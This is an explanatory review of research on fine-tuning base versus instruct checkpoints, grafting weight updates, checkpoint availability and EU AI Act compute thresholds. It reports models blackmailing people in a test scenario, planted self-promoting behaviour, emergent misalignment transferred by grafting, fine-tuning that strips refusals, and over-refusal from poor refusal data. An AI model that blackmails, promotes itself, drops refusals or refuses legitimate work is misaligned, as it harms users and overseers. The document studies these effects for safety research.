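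Grafting did not restore all of the instruct checkpoint's behaviour. On GSM8K, the grafted model usually found the right number but often didn't write it in the required format. The news training had already caused some of this in the base model, whose score fell from 49.2 to 39.0 when answers had to be in the required format, but by only 2.5 points when any format was accepted. A developer whose software reads the answers automatically would need to check for this.

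Jindal and colleagues' results show that grafting preserves an assistant's abilities, but not how much of the new material the assistant knows, because they didn't ask any of the models about the news. They also added the post-training difference to DocChat, a model that another company had built from the Llama 3 base to answer questions about documents. This raised DocChat's IFEval score from 20.9 to 32.9, but they didn't measure how well it still answered questions about documents.

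Jindal and colleagues also transferred post-training between model generations by adding the difference between one generation's instruct and base weights to another generation's base. The Llama 3 base scored 37.5 on IFEval after they added the Llama 3.1 difference, slightly better than Llama 3's instruct version. The same method barely helped when they used the 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, raising the Qwen2 base's score from 14.1 to 14.2. Jindal and colleagues think the models' small size is the reason, but the Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 bases may also differ more than the two Llama bases do.

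### Grafting SFT updates

Developers can also graft updates learned from questions and answers. Wu and colleagues trained 13 language models on 2,000 examples from Infinity-Instruct, a general instruction collection. Using both full fine-tuning and LoRA, they either trained the instruct checkpoint directly or trained the base checkpoint and then grafted the update onto the instruct checkpoint.

Their evaluation has 19 benchmarks: seven for mathematics, three for programming and nine for knowledge and reasoning. The scores below average the three groups and both training methods:

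| Instruct model | Untouched | Trained directly | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.0 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.6 | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 51.5 | 44.6 | 52.6 |
| Falcon3-10B | 57.0 | 60.1 | 59.7 |
| Yi-6B | 21.5 | 23.5 | 23.3 |

Grafting raised the scores of all 13 models, by 0.5 to 3.5 points over the untouched versions. Direct training was much less predictable, with changes from −6.8 to +3.0 points. Grafting seems to make training safer more than it helps the model learn more. Its advantage was large where direct training did harm, as in Gemma-3-4B, and small or absent where direct training already worked.

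Wu and colleagues write that their method, grafting, "consistently outperforms" conventional tuning, but direct training gave slightly better results with Falcon3-10B and Yi-6B. It also did better with one of the four models they trained to answer questions about charts, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which went from 22.1 to 74.4 with direct training and to 74.1 with grafting.

The training recipe may explain part of grafting's advantage. For Qwen3-4B, grafting led by 1.3 points with full fine-tuning and by 6.2 with LoRA. Almost half of the LoRA-trained model's loss in programming came from one part of one benchmark, where its score fell from 41.8 to 13.1. A gentler recipe could have avoided much of this drop.

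On Llama-3.2-1B, Wu and colleagues tried four learning rates for each method and kept the best result. Grafting still led at every LoRA rank from 4 to 512, so a single bad learning rate doesn't fully explain its advantage.

The training curves suggest why. At the start of fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B's instruct checkpoint had a loss 22.6% higher than the base checkpoint's and a gradient 3.25 times as large. The examples were evidently less like the text the instruct checkpoint had learned to produce, so they pushed its weights harder.

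This may matter especially for reasoning models. Wu and colleagues ran most of their tests with Qwen3's thinking mode off. With it on, the directly trained Qwen3-8B fell more than 30% behind the untouched model, even when each had many attempts at a problem, while the grafted version kept up with the untouched one.

In these experiments, grafting preserved skill in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The experiments don't show whether it also preserved instruction following or refusals, because the 19 benchmarks include neither IFEval nor a safety test.

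### A medical test with all three options

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues compared direct training of both checkpoints with grafting. They used LoRA to train Llama-3.2-1B on 1,000 worked medical answers and averaged five medical benchmarks:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Instruct, untouched | 32.20 |
| Instruct, trained | 31.35 |
| Base, untouched | 29.54 |
| Base, trained | 30.09 |
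| Base update grafted onto instruct | 34.90 |
| Instruct update grafted onto base | 29.24 |

Only grafting beat the untouched instruct checkpoint. The update learned on the instruct checkpoint didn't help either model, which fits the idea that the base learns a more useful update from this data.

The trained base had a lower average than the grafted model, but it scored 1.0 points higher on MedQA and 0.5 higher on the medical questions in GPQA. More than 60% of the gap between their averages came from the medical part of MMLU-Pro, where the base scored only 13.1 before training. Several of the other scores are close to guessing because the model is very small. A larger model would give a much better test of whether grafting helps in medicine.

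Results from other specialized data are mixed. Grafting an update trained on 2,000 programming examples onto Qwen3-8B raised its mathematics average from 74.5 to 77.4 and its programming average from 72.7 to 73.5. Most of the mathematics gain came from a contest with only 30 questions, on which the grafted model solved five more. When Wu and colleagues used a small set of mathematics solutions, direct training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics average from 56.8 to 54.2, while grafting lowered it only to 55.7.

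### Learning new names without believing everything

*Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg et al., 2026) examined a subtler kind of damage. It used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated articles and reports that present an invented fact or behaviour as real. Safety researchers use this method to build models with known flaws to study. It is also a fair approximation of training on company documents full of product names the model has never seen.

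The documents described an invented company, Nexus Research, whose AI model had one of four unusual behaviours, such as promoting itself or expressing concern about animal welfare. After training on these documents, a model should treat Nexus Research as real but still identify other invented companies as nonexistent.

To test this, Nutter and colleagues used 146 real, fictional and made-up names that weren't in the documents. They asked questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional?" and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They then calculated

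separation = average belief in real names − average belief in made-up names

and called the loss of separation during training reality drift. They also measured decisiveness, or how strongly and consistently the model prefers one item to another in a set of 500. The last column shows how clearly the model displayed the trained behaviour. All scores are averages over the four behaviours:

| Model | Belief in the trained names | Separation | Decisiveness | Trained behaviour |
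|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untouched | 25.1 | 87.4 | 65.3 | 24.5 |
| Trained directly | 95.1 | 31.4 | 33.4 | 60.9 |
| Grafted | 98.1 | 69.7 | 44.5 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untouched | 38.5 | 78.0 | 84.8 | 27.2 |
| Trained directly | 94.8 | 22.6 | 41.6 | 74.6 |
| Grafted | 97.8 | 66.1 | 73.3 | 42.5 |

Grafting avoided 68% of the reality drift in Qwen and 78% in Llama, and the grafted models rated the trained names as real just as strongly as the directly trained models did. The directly trained Qwen model gave Tyrell Corporation, a company from *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, compared with 18% for the grafted model and 3% for the untouched one.

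These percentages come from comparing only two possible answers, and the model was often unlikely to give either, so Nutter and colleagues also let the models write full replies and had another model judge them. Among clear replies, the directly trained Qwen model treated made-up names as real 58% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the grafted one. The advantage of grafting therefore doesn't come from the scoring method.

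This kind of drift could be serious in a medical or legal assistant. A model that has learned that unfamiliar names are usually real may accept an invented drug or court case from a user. Nutter and colleagues didn't test this in a practical domain.

### Beliefs transfer better than behaviour

The main disadvantage of grafting, shown in the last column of the table, is that it can change behaviour less than direct training does. Grafting gave Llama-3.3-70B the belief in Nexus Research but only about a third of the increase in trained behaviour that direct training produced. The gap was much smaller in Qwen.

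Grafting might therefore do less damage partly because it changes the model less. A second experiment makes this unlikely as a full explanation. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on five false claims and compared the grafted model with an early checkpoint of the directly trained one, chosen because it believed the claims about as strongly:

| Qwen3-14B | Belief in the claims | General ability | Separation | Decisiveness |
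|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Trained directly, early checkpoint | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

At nearly equal belief, the grafted model kept almost all of its general ability, while the directly trained one lost 12.6 points.

After the first round of training on documents, Nutter and colleagues trained the models with unusual behaviours on chat transcripts. This nearly closed the behaviour gap in Llama, where the grafted models scored 61.8 and the directly trained ones 63.9. In Qwen, however, instruction following suffered. The grafted models' average IFEval score fell from 78.5 to 59.2, about 9.5 points below that of the directly trained models, so grafting evidently doesn't protect a model from later fine-tuning. The grafted model was clearly worse for two of the behaviours and clearly better for one.

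The benefit was also smaller in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters. Grafting avoided 37% of the loss of separation, and general ability was about the same with either method. This was a single training run, and Nutter and colleagues hadn't optimized the settings for such a large model.

### Does it have to be the base?

Any checkpoint earlier than the final one might work as well as the base. If so, a developer could train on a public SFT checkpoint and add the update to the final model. Nutter and colleagues tested this with Olmo 3 32B. They trained updates on the checkpoint before post-training and on the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints, then added each update to the final instruct model.

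Only the update learned before post-training avoided most of the damage. It left separation at 69.5, against 72.1 in the untouched model, while the other updates lowered it to between 41.8 and 48.7. Even an update learned right after SFT did about as much damage as direct training.

The same update worked on every later checkpoint tested. A developer could therefore train once and reuse the update for each new instruct version of the same base. But the trained behaviour was again weaker, at 42.4 compared with 57.0 after direct training.

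Grafting only approximates the full process, in which post-training follows domain training. Nutter and colleagues ran a small version of that process on Qwen3-14B-Base, with 200,000 post-training examples. A model that had seen the documents before post-training showed almost no reality drift, whereas grafting avoided only 34% of the drift that direct training caused. The grafted model also lost some mathematical ability. It scored 65% on GSM8K, compared with 82% for a similar model that hadn't seen the documents and 3% for the directly trained model. Lower learning rates reduced the loss from direct training only by weakening the trained behaviour.

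The weight equation does not capture how post-training on a domain-trained base can adjust to the new material. Grafting instead adds a weight difference from Alibaba's or Meta's post-training, which was done without that material.

### Portuguese drilling reports

In *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering*, Guerra, Paes and colleagues (2026) used grafting to adapt models to oil companies' daily drilling reports, which are full of abbreviations and technical terms. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 17,000 reports in Portuguese, then tested the models on questions about such reports.

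They also scaled the domain update before adding it:

instruct + λ × domain update

At λ = 1, the model receives the full update, and at λ = 0 it is the unchanged instruct checkpoint. Changing λ requires no further training.

Grafting beat direct training on the raw reports at every saved checkpoint in both models. At full strength, though, the best grafted Qwen model only matched the untouched instruct model, and the grafted Llama model did worse than the untouched one. Weaker updates helped. The table shows how closely the models' answers matched the reference answers, with the best λ in brackets. It also includes SFT of the instruct checkpoint on questions and answers about the reports:

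| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reports, grafted at full strength | 68.8 | 63.2 |
| Raw reports, grafted at the best strength | 71.9 (0.3) | 68.5 (0.4) |
| SFT on questions and answers | 75.7 (0.7) | 75.5 (0.8) |
| Both updates combined | 74.6 | 76.0 |

Ordinary SFT of the instruct checkpoint worked considerably better than grafting the raw reports, and combining the two added at most half a point. If a developer has even a modest set of good questions and answers, training on the raw text may not be worth the effort. But each test question came with the relevant passage, so the models didn't need to remember much from the reports. Raw text could be more valuable for an assistant that has to answer without being given the documents.

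The reported gains from adjusting λ are probably somewhat overstated, because Guerra and colleagues tried ten values of λ at each of five checkpoints and picked the best using the same test questions on which they reported results. Their metric, BERTScore, measures similarity in meaning rather than correctness, so an answer with the wrong depth or date could still score well.

### How strong should the update be?

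The best strength varies so much between experiments that a developer should tune it for each model and task. On the drilling reports, it was 0.3 to 0.4. When Wu and colleagues scaled their general instruction update for Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics scores stayed between 59.0 and 59.9 at every strength from 0.5 to 1.5, compared with 56.2 for the untouched model.

Nutter and colleagues needed much stronger updates to transfer emergent misalignment. They trained Qwen3-14B on conversations containing bad medical advice. Direct training made 15.0% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. With the grafted update, the share was 0.13% at normal strength and 15.8% at three times that strength, where the answers were still mostly coherent.

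This adds to the evidence that emergent misalignment doesn't depend on post-training, because the model learned the harmful update before any post-training. It also suggests that updates from chat data can be too weak at normal strength. Wu and colleagues found useful but small gains at that strength, and a large change in behaviour might have required a stronger update. A developer who grafts a specialist's tone or way of working should measure that behaviour as well as accuracy. If the behaviour is too weak, increasing λ is worth trying before training again.

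Choosing λ requires examples outside the final test set, and the choice should account for old abilities as well as the new task. For example, halving the chat vector made the Chinese model answer in the right language but also made many more of its answers unsafe.

### Refusals after grafting

Hardly any of these studies measure refusals. In the 2023 Llama 2 experiments, adding post-training to a Chinese model greatly reduced unsafe answers, which is encouraging, but the model is old and some of the safer answers were in the wrong language. Jindal et al., Wu et al. and Guerra et al. reported no tests with harmful requests. Nutter et al. included XSTest but left it out of the averages they use to compare general ability.

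They did test safety in another way, on versions of the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron Super. Another team had trained one version on documents about good conduct before post-training. In a scenario designed to elicit blackmail, this version blackmailed someone 31.5% of the time after SFT, compared with 37% for a version trained without the documents. Grafting the effect of the documents onto the second version cut its rate to 1.2%.

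Grafting may have worked better here because the update was added after post-training, which had removed much of the documents' effect in the other model. Grafting is a promising way to add good behaviour, but these documents were meant to make the model safer, so the result doesn't show whether a grafted update from ordinary medical or legal data leaves refusals intact.

Du and colleagues found that the base's refusal direction had little effect on two of the three instruct checkpoints they tested, so an update learned on the base might mostly leave the instruct checkpoint's refusals intact. But the update could still teach the model to answer every request, as general instruction data often does in direct training. One could test this by training on Alpaca or Dolly from both checkpoints, grafting the base's update onto the instruct checkpoint, and comparing harmful compliance and false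 refusals.

### What grafting requires

Training costs the same as ordinary fine-tuning, but the developer needs both the base and instruct checkpoints of the same model. Wu and colleagues point out that this requirement rules out models such as Qwen3-32B.

The weights also have to match in shape. When Huang and colleagues added Mistral's post-training to Breeze, a Chinese model built on Mistral 7B, they had to leave out the embedding and output layers because Breeze had a larger vocabulary. Adding new tokens during domain training will cause the same problem. If the data uses a chat template, it should be the instruct checkpoint's template, as it was when Nutter and colleagues trained the Qwen base on conversations.

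Without a base checkpoint, a developer can still reduce the damage from training on raw text. Nutter and colleagues put a short tag at the start of every training document so that the model could associate the new style and claims with the tag. In directly trained Qwen models, this lowered average belief in made-up names from 58.8% to 27.7%, but it also weakened the trained behaviour by about 13 points. A developer can also train the instruct checkpoint directly and then repair it by distilling from the original, as Thinking Machines did after training Qwen3-8B on company documents. No study seems to have compared that repair with grafting on the same data.

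## Which checkpoints can deployers get, and which do they choose?

As of late 2026, developers can download base checkpoints for many open-weight models, but not all. Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service usually start from a post-trained model, though Amazon also sells access to earlier checkpoints. Most advice on choosing between base and post-trained checkpoints comes without data, and the common rule of choosing by dataset size fits the evidence poorly.

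### Which open-weight models come with a base?

| Model | Developer | Public base checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | No |
| Qwen3.5 2B and 9B | Alibaba | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | None mentioned in the model card |
| Phi-4 and Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | No |
| Ling-3.0 tiny and flash | Ant Group | Yes, with two earlier checkpoints each |
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | Yes, with checkpoints from the other stages |
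| Prelude 9B | OpenEuroLLM | Yes, with earlier checkpoints |

Alibaba releases base checkpoints inconsistently, even within one generation. Users opened at least six threads on Hugging Face over about half a year to ask for the Qwen3-32B base. A thread there about the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B is titled "Two of the base models are missing". In *No base model*, a thread started by ricardo-rei, a user pointed out that Alibaba was advertising results for a base version of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B that nobody could find. Alibaba had compared it with Qwen3-32B-Base, which outsiders couldn't download either.

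Qwen3.5, released in early 2026, has public base checkpoints, including 2B and 9B versions. It is less clear whether Qwen3.8 will have them. Alibaba released two Qwen3.8 models in August 2026, and neither the release list on Qwen's GitHub page nor the 27B model's card mentions a base checkpoint. The release list is weak evidence, because it also omits the Qwen3.5 base checkpoints.

A base can also be released after the post-trained model, so a developer who checks on release day may not find one. Ant Group opened the weights of Ling-3.0-flash on August 7 and Ling-3.0-tiny on August 11, then released the base models for both on August 20, according to 智东西's *开发者要基座模型，蚂蚁真给了！6大训练关键节点同步开源* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

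The Ling release is unusually useful for fine-tuning. For each of the two models, Ant published a checkpoint from pretraining, one from midtraining and a final base. It made the final base by averaging several checkpoints instead of lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining, as is usual. Kotha and Liang had asked developers to release checkpoints from before that drop, because such checkpoints may be easier to fine-tune. The earlier Ling checkpoints seem close to what they wanted. Both models follow the same training plan, so a developer can test a recipe on the 7.9-billion-parameter model before paying to run it on the 124-billion-parameter one.

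Other groups release base models mainly for research and adaptation. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, announced the nine-billion-parameter Prelude on December 2, 2026, with its training code and logs (GeekRadar, *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record*, 2026). On November 30, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released five small base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters (Ai2, *Introducing Olmicro*). It had already published the full sequence of Ettinger and colleagues' Olmo 3 checkpoints. When a release contains only base models, the developer has to do all the post-training and has no instruct checkpoint to graft an update onto.

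A developer can support fine-tuning without releasing a base checkpoint. Meta opened the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 in October 2026 with software for SFT and reinforcement learning, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), but both methods work just as well on a post-trained checkpoint.

### Why Microsoft keeps the Phi-4 base private

Microsoft has given safety as its reason for not releasing a Phi-4 base model. In *Base model*, a Hugging Face discussion, the user mrfakename asked about one, and a Microsoft representative replied that safety guidelines made a release difficult because a model without post-training "can say unwanted things". The company had no final plans but was "trying". *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, which had to leave Phi-4 out of its comparison of base and instruct models, also attributes the missing base to safety concerns. The same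 user later asked about a Phi-4-mini base in another discussion, *base model*, and Microsoft answered that it didn't plan to release one, without giving a reason.

Withholding the base model prevents people from casually using a model that has had no safety training. It does much less to stop someone who wants a model without refusals, since ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instruction data can remove many of an instruct checkpoint's refusals. It also prevents well-meaning developers from training the base and adding the resulting weight update to the instruct model.

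### What the word "base" leaves open

A public base checkpoint may have had some training as an assistant. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-9B-Base describes the weights as "pre-trained only", but lists the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". A developer who wanted a clean starting point started a thread asking Qwen whether the model had received instruction tuning, safety training, tool-use training or midtraining on chat data, but the thread shows no answer.

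The contradiction may be a copying error, because the card for the post-trained Qwen3.8-27B has the same line. That would rule out the most worrying reading, but the developer still wouldn't know whether pretraining or midtraining included instruction data, as in many recent models. Prelude 9B is more open but has a similar gap. OpenEuroLLM has released the data from the main training phase but not yet from the final phase, where other developers often add instruction data.

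According to the Qwen3.5 card, Alibaba trained the chat template's control tokens in the base model. This avoids a common problem with base checkpoints, in which these tokens' embeddings are untrained and LoRA leaves them frozen. A developer using LoRA with the official template therefore shouldn't need to train any of the embedding table. In Qwen3.5-9B, that table holds 4,096 numbers for each of 248,320 tokens, or about a billion weights, which is 11% of the model.

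Alibaba says the base checkpoint is meant for fine-tuning, experiments and research, "not direct interaction". Hugging Face counted 430,144 downloads of it in one month. There is clearly demand for base checkpoints, but downloads don't show how many people fine-tuned the model or deployed it.

### Fine-tuning through a company's service

Many organisations upload examples to a company that fine-tunes and hosts a model for them, so they never download weights. In the usual arrangement, as *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) describes it, the company first puts its model through instruction tuning and preference training, then trains it much more lightly on the customer's data, typically with LoRA. The company doesn't repeat the expensive preference training afterwards, so it implicitly assumes that the model will still refuse harmful requests.

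That assumption is risky for general instruction data, which weakened refusals in most of the open models that Cao and colleagues tested. A company can reduce the risk by making the original model harder to change, adding safety examples during the customer's training, or repairing the model afterwards. Customers would find it hard to tell which of the many proposed defences is best. Of the 24 that Hossain and colleagues looked at, more than 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other method used.

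The term "base model" can be confusing on these services. Microsoft offers *qwen3-32b* on its Foundry platform for fine-tuning only and adds in the listing, "Base model inference is not currently available." Here "base model" seems to mean the model before the customer's fine-tuning. Alibaba never published a Qwen3-32B base checkpoint, so the customer is almost certainly starting from the post-trained one.

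AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lets customers start from checkpoints of Amazon's Nova models saved during pretraining, midtraining or post-training (*Amazon Nova Forge*, 2025). The service has been generally available since December 2, 2025. Customers can continue pretraining on their own text, fine-tune with LoRA or update every weight. AWS recommends starting from the earliest stage for customers with large amounts of unstructured data.

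Nova Forge also lets customers mix their data with Amazon-selected data at every stage of training. AWS says this helps the model learn from the customer's data with less risk of forgetting skills such as reasoning. The claim is plausible because this mixing is a form of replay, which reduced forgetting in several experiments. Developers who fine-tune open-weight models usually have to improvise replay data, since few companies publish what they trained on. AWS gives no figures comparing the starting points, so a customer can't tell from its description how much starting from an early checkpoint helps.

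Someone who starts from an early Nova checkpoint also gives up some or all of Amazon's post-training. To make up for this, AWS includes a toolkit for training models to follow Amazon's responsible AI guidelines and for moderating their answers after deployment. This moderation can help even if fine-tuning has weakened the model's own refusals. It is part of the AWS service, so someone who downloads open weights has to build their own.

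### Does the advice match the evidence?

Unsloth gives the most specific advice. It recommends the base model for datasets with more than 1,000 rows, either checkpoint for 300 to 1,000 good rows, and usually the instruct model for fewer than 300. It cites no data for these thresholds. The same guide also recommends starting with instruct models in general, because they work with chat templates and need less data.

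The upper threshold fails on proofs and competition programming, where the base stayed far behind even with many more than 1,000 examples. On narrow tasks, the two starting points performed about equally, so a large dataset was no reason to prefer the base there either. The base did better only on the how-to instructions, where SFT hardly helped.

The rule has some merit if the rows are varied, carefully written conversations. *LIMA* turned a large base model into an assistant with 1,000 of them. But a thousand rows of domain data are usually much more alike, and rows can differ greatly in length. At the average lengths in Shi and colleagues' experiments, a thousand short domain answers would contain about 30,000 tokens, and a thousand answers to general instructions about 340,000.

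Unsloth favours the instruct checkpoint for small datasets, saying this preserves its ability to follow instructions. Gentle fine-tuning probably does preserve it, but a small dataset doesn't guarantee that old behaviour survives. In Guo and colleagues' tests, full fine-tuning on just 100 Alpaca examples removed most of an instruct checkpoint's refusals, while LoRA on the same number left them intact.

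The thresholds also don't account for refusals. A developer who follows the rule and trains a base checkpoint on 2,000 rows of customer complaints won't teach the model which requests to refuse. The developer also needs perhaps 200 safety examples, plus some harmless requests that look dangerous.

A different argument for the base appears in a Hugging Face discussion, *Why an instruct model may not be ideal for further fine-tuning?*, started by the user LucienShui. The person who replied compared three options:

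1. Fine-tune the base on the new data only.
2. Fine-tune the base on general instructions and the new data together.
3. Fine-tune the base on general instructions first and the new data second, which is roughly what starting from an instruct checkpoint means.

They expected one of the first two to work best, depending on the task, and recommended the base because it allows all three. They acknowledged that they had no reference for this and that there was "no guarantee".

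The argument is reasonable if post-training is a modest amount of SFT that the developer could repeat. It is much weaker for a modern reasoning model, because post-training then includes long reinforcement learning that uses problems and scoring software the developer doesn't have. In practice, the developer can get the third option only by starting from the released checkpoint. This may be why the base did so badly on programming and proofs.

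Model developers give less guidance. Alibaba recommends tools such as Unsloth, Swift and Llama-Factory for fine-tuning Qwen, but doesn't specify a checkpoint in its main instructions. Ant Group's base models are reportedly suited to further training for code, complex reasoning, long documents and specialized fields. That favours the base for continued pretraining, where training an instruct checkpoint directly on raw text can damage its instruction following. It offers little guidance for a developer who has only a few thousand questions and answers.

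Unsloth's best advice is to fine-tune both the base and instruction-tuned checkpoints when possible and compare the results. With LoRA and a small model, this may take only a few hours, and it bases the choice on performance on the actual task rather than on the number of training examples.

### What developers of specialized models have done

No survey seems to record how often deployers start from each checkpoint. Published models show both choices, and the reasons are often practical.

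Foundation AI built an 8-billion-parameter security model on Llama 3.1 and published it as a base checkpoint. It warns in its report that instruct models may add unwanted phrases before an answer. Anyone who turns this base into an assistant has to teach it to refuse harmful requests, which is hard because a legitimate question about malware can look much like a harmful one. A few hundred badly worded refusals in the training data could make the model refuse much of its legitimate work.

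Medical developers have often started from post-trained models, as *MeditronFO* did with several model families. Fine-tuning such a model may make it less safe. II-Medical-8B, built on the post-trained Qwen3-8B, was less safe than Qwen3-8B on *JMedEthicBench*. There seems to be no version built from the Qwen3-8B base for comparison.

In coding, Ahmad and colleagues used both kinds of checkpoint, whereas Huang and colleagues argued for keeping the reasoning model. The developers of Intern-S1 first tried both kinds on a small model. The instruction-tuned checkpoint did better only in coding, so the best starting point can differ by skill even within one project.

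### What model cards and licences say about safety

Developers of instruct checkpoints often describe their safety work in detail. Microsoft, for example, tested Phi-4 before release with public safety benchmarks and simulated hostile conversations. Its AI Red Team, a group that looks for ways to make models misbehave, then tested the model with ordinary conversations and with attempts to get around its safety training.

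These results apply to the checkpoint that Microsoft released and may not hold after fine-tuning. In its card for Phi-4-mini, reproduced in NVIDIA's *microsoft phi 4 mini instruct*, Microsoft makes developers responsible for evaluating accuracy, safety and fairness and dealing with any problems before using the model for a specific purpose, particularly a high-risk one. It also reminds them to follow the laws that apply to their use.

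A base checkpoint may come with no safety results. Alibaba's card for Qwen3.5-9B-Base reports none, and almost the only guidance it gives on safe use is a warning against interacting with the model directly. The permissive licences of Phi-4 (MIT) and Prelude 9B (Apache 2.0) let people modify the models without requiring a safety test after fine-tuning, and they provide the models without any warranty.

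### When does a fine-tuner count as a provider in the EU?

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document how they trained the model and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and was trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs.

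Someone who fine-tunes such a model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. The Commission's test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that pose systemic risk, meaning they could do harm on a large scale, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose this risk.

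Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't come close. A standard estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. For a nine-billion-parameter model and a large dataset of 100 million tokens, this gives

6 × (9 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 5.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The lower limit of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP is about 6,000 times higher. The developer would have to train the model on roughly 600 billion tokens to reach it. Starting from a base checkpoint usually takes more training than an instruct one, but the difference is far too small to change a fine-tuner's legal position under this test.

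The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the limit, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). When a modification does reach it, the new provider has duties only for that modification, so it documents its changes and new training data instead of the whole model. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for model providers with fines, but providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

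The compute test is a poor guide to safety, because fine-tuning on a small set of general instructions can remove much of an instruct checkpoint's refusal behaviour while using a tiny fraction of the compute limit. The European Commission says that its guidelines aren't legally binding, that each case needs its own assessment and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

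A company that stays below the limit can still have duties under the Act, which sets separate obligations for those who build AI systems on top of a model. The model's provider normally has to tell them about the model's intended tasks, its limitations and the origin of its training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless the model poses systemic risk, but they still have to publish the summary of their training data. For someone starting from an open base checkpoint, that summary could be one of the few official clues to whether the model has already been trained on instructions.
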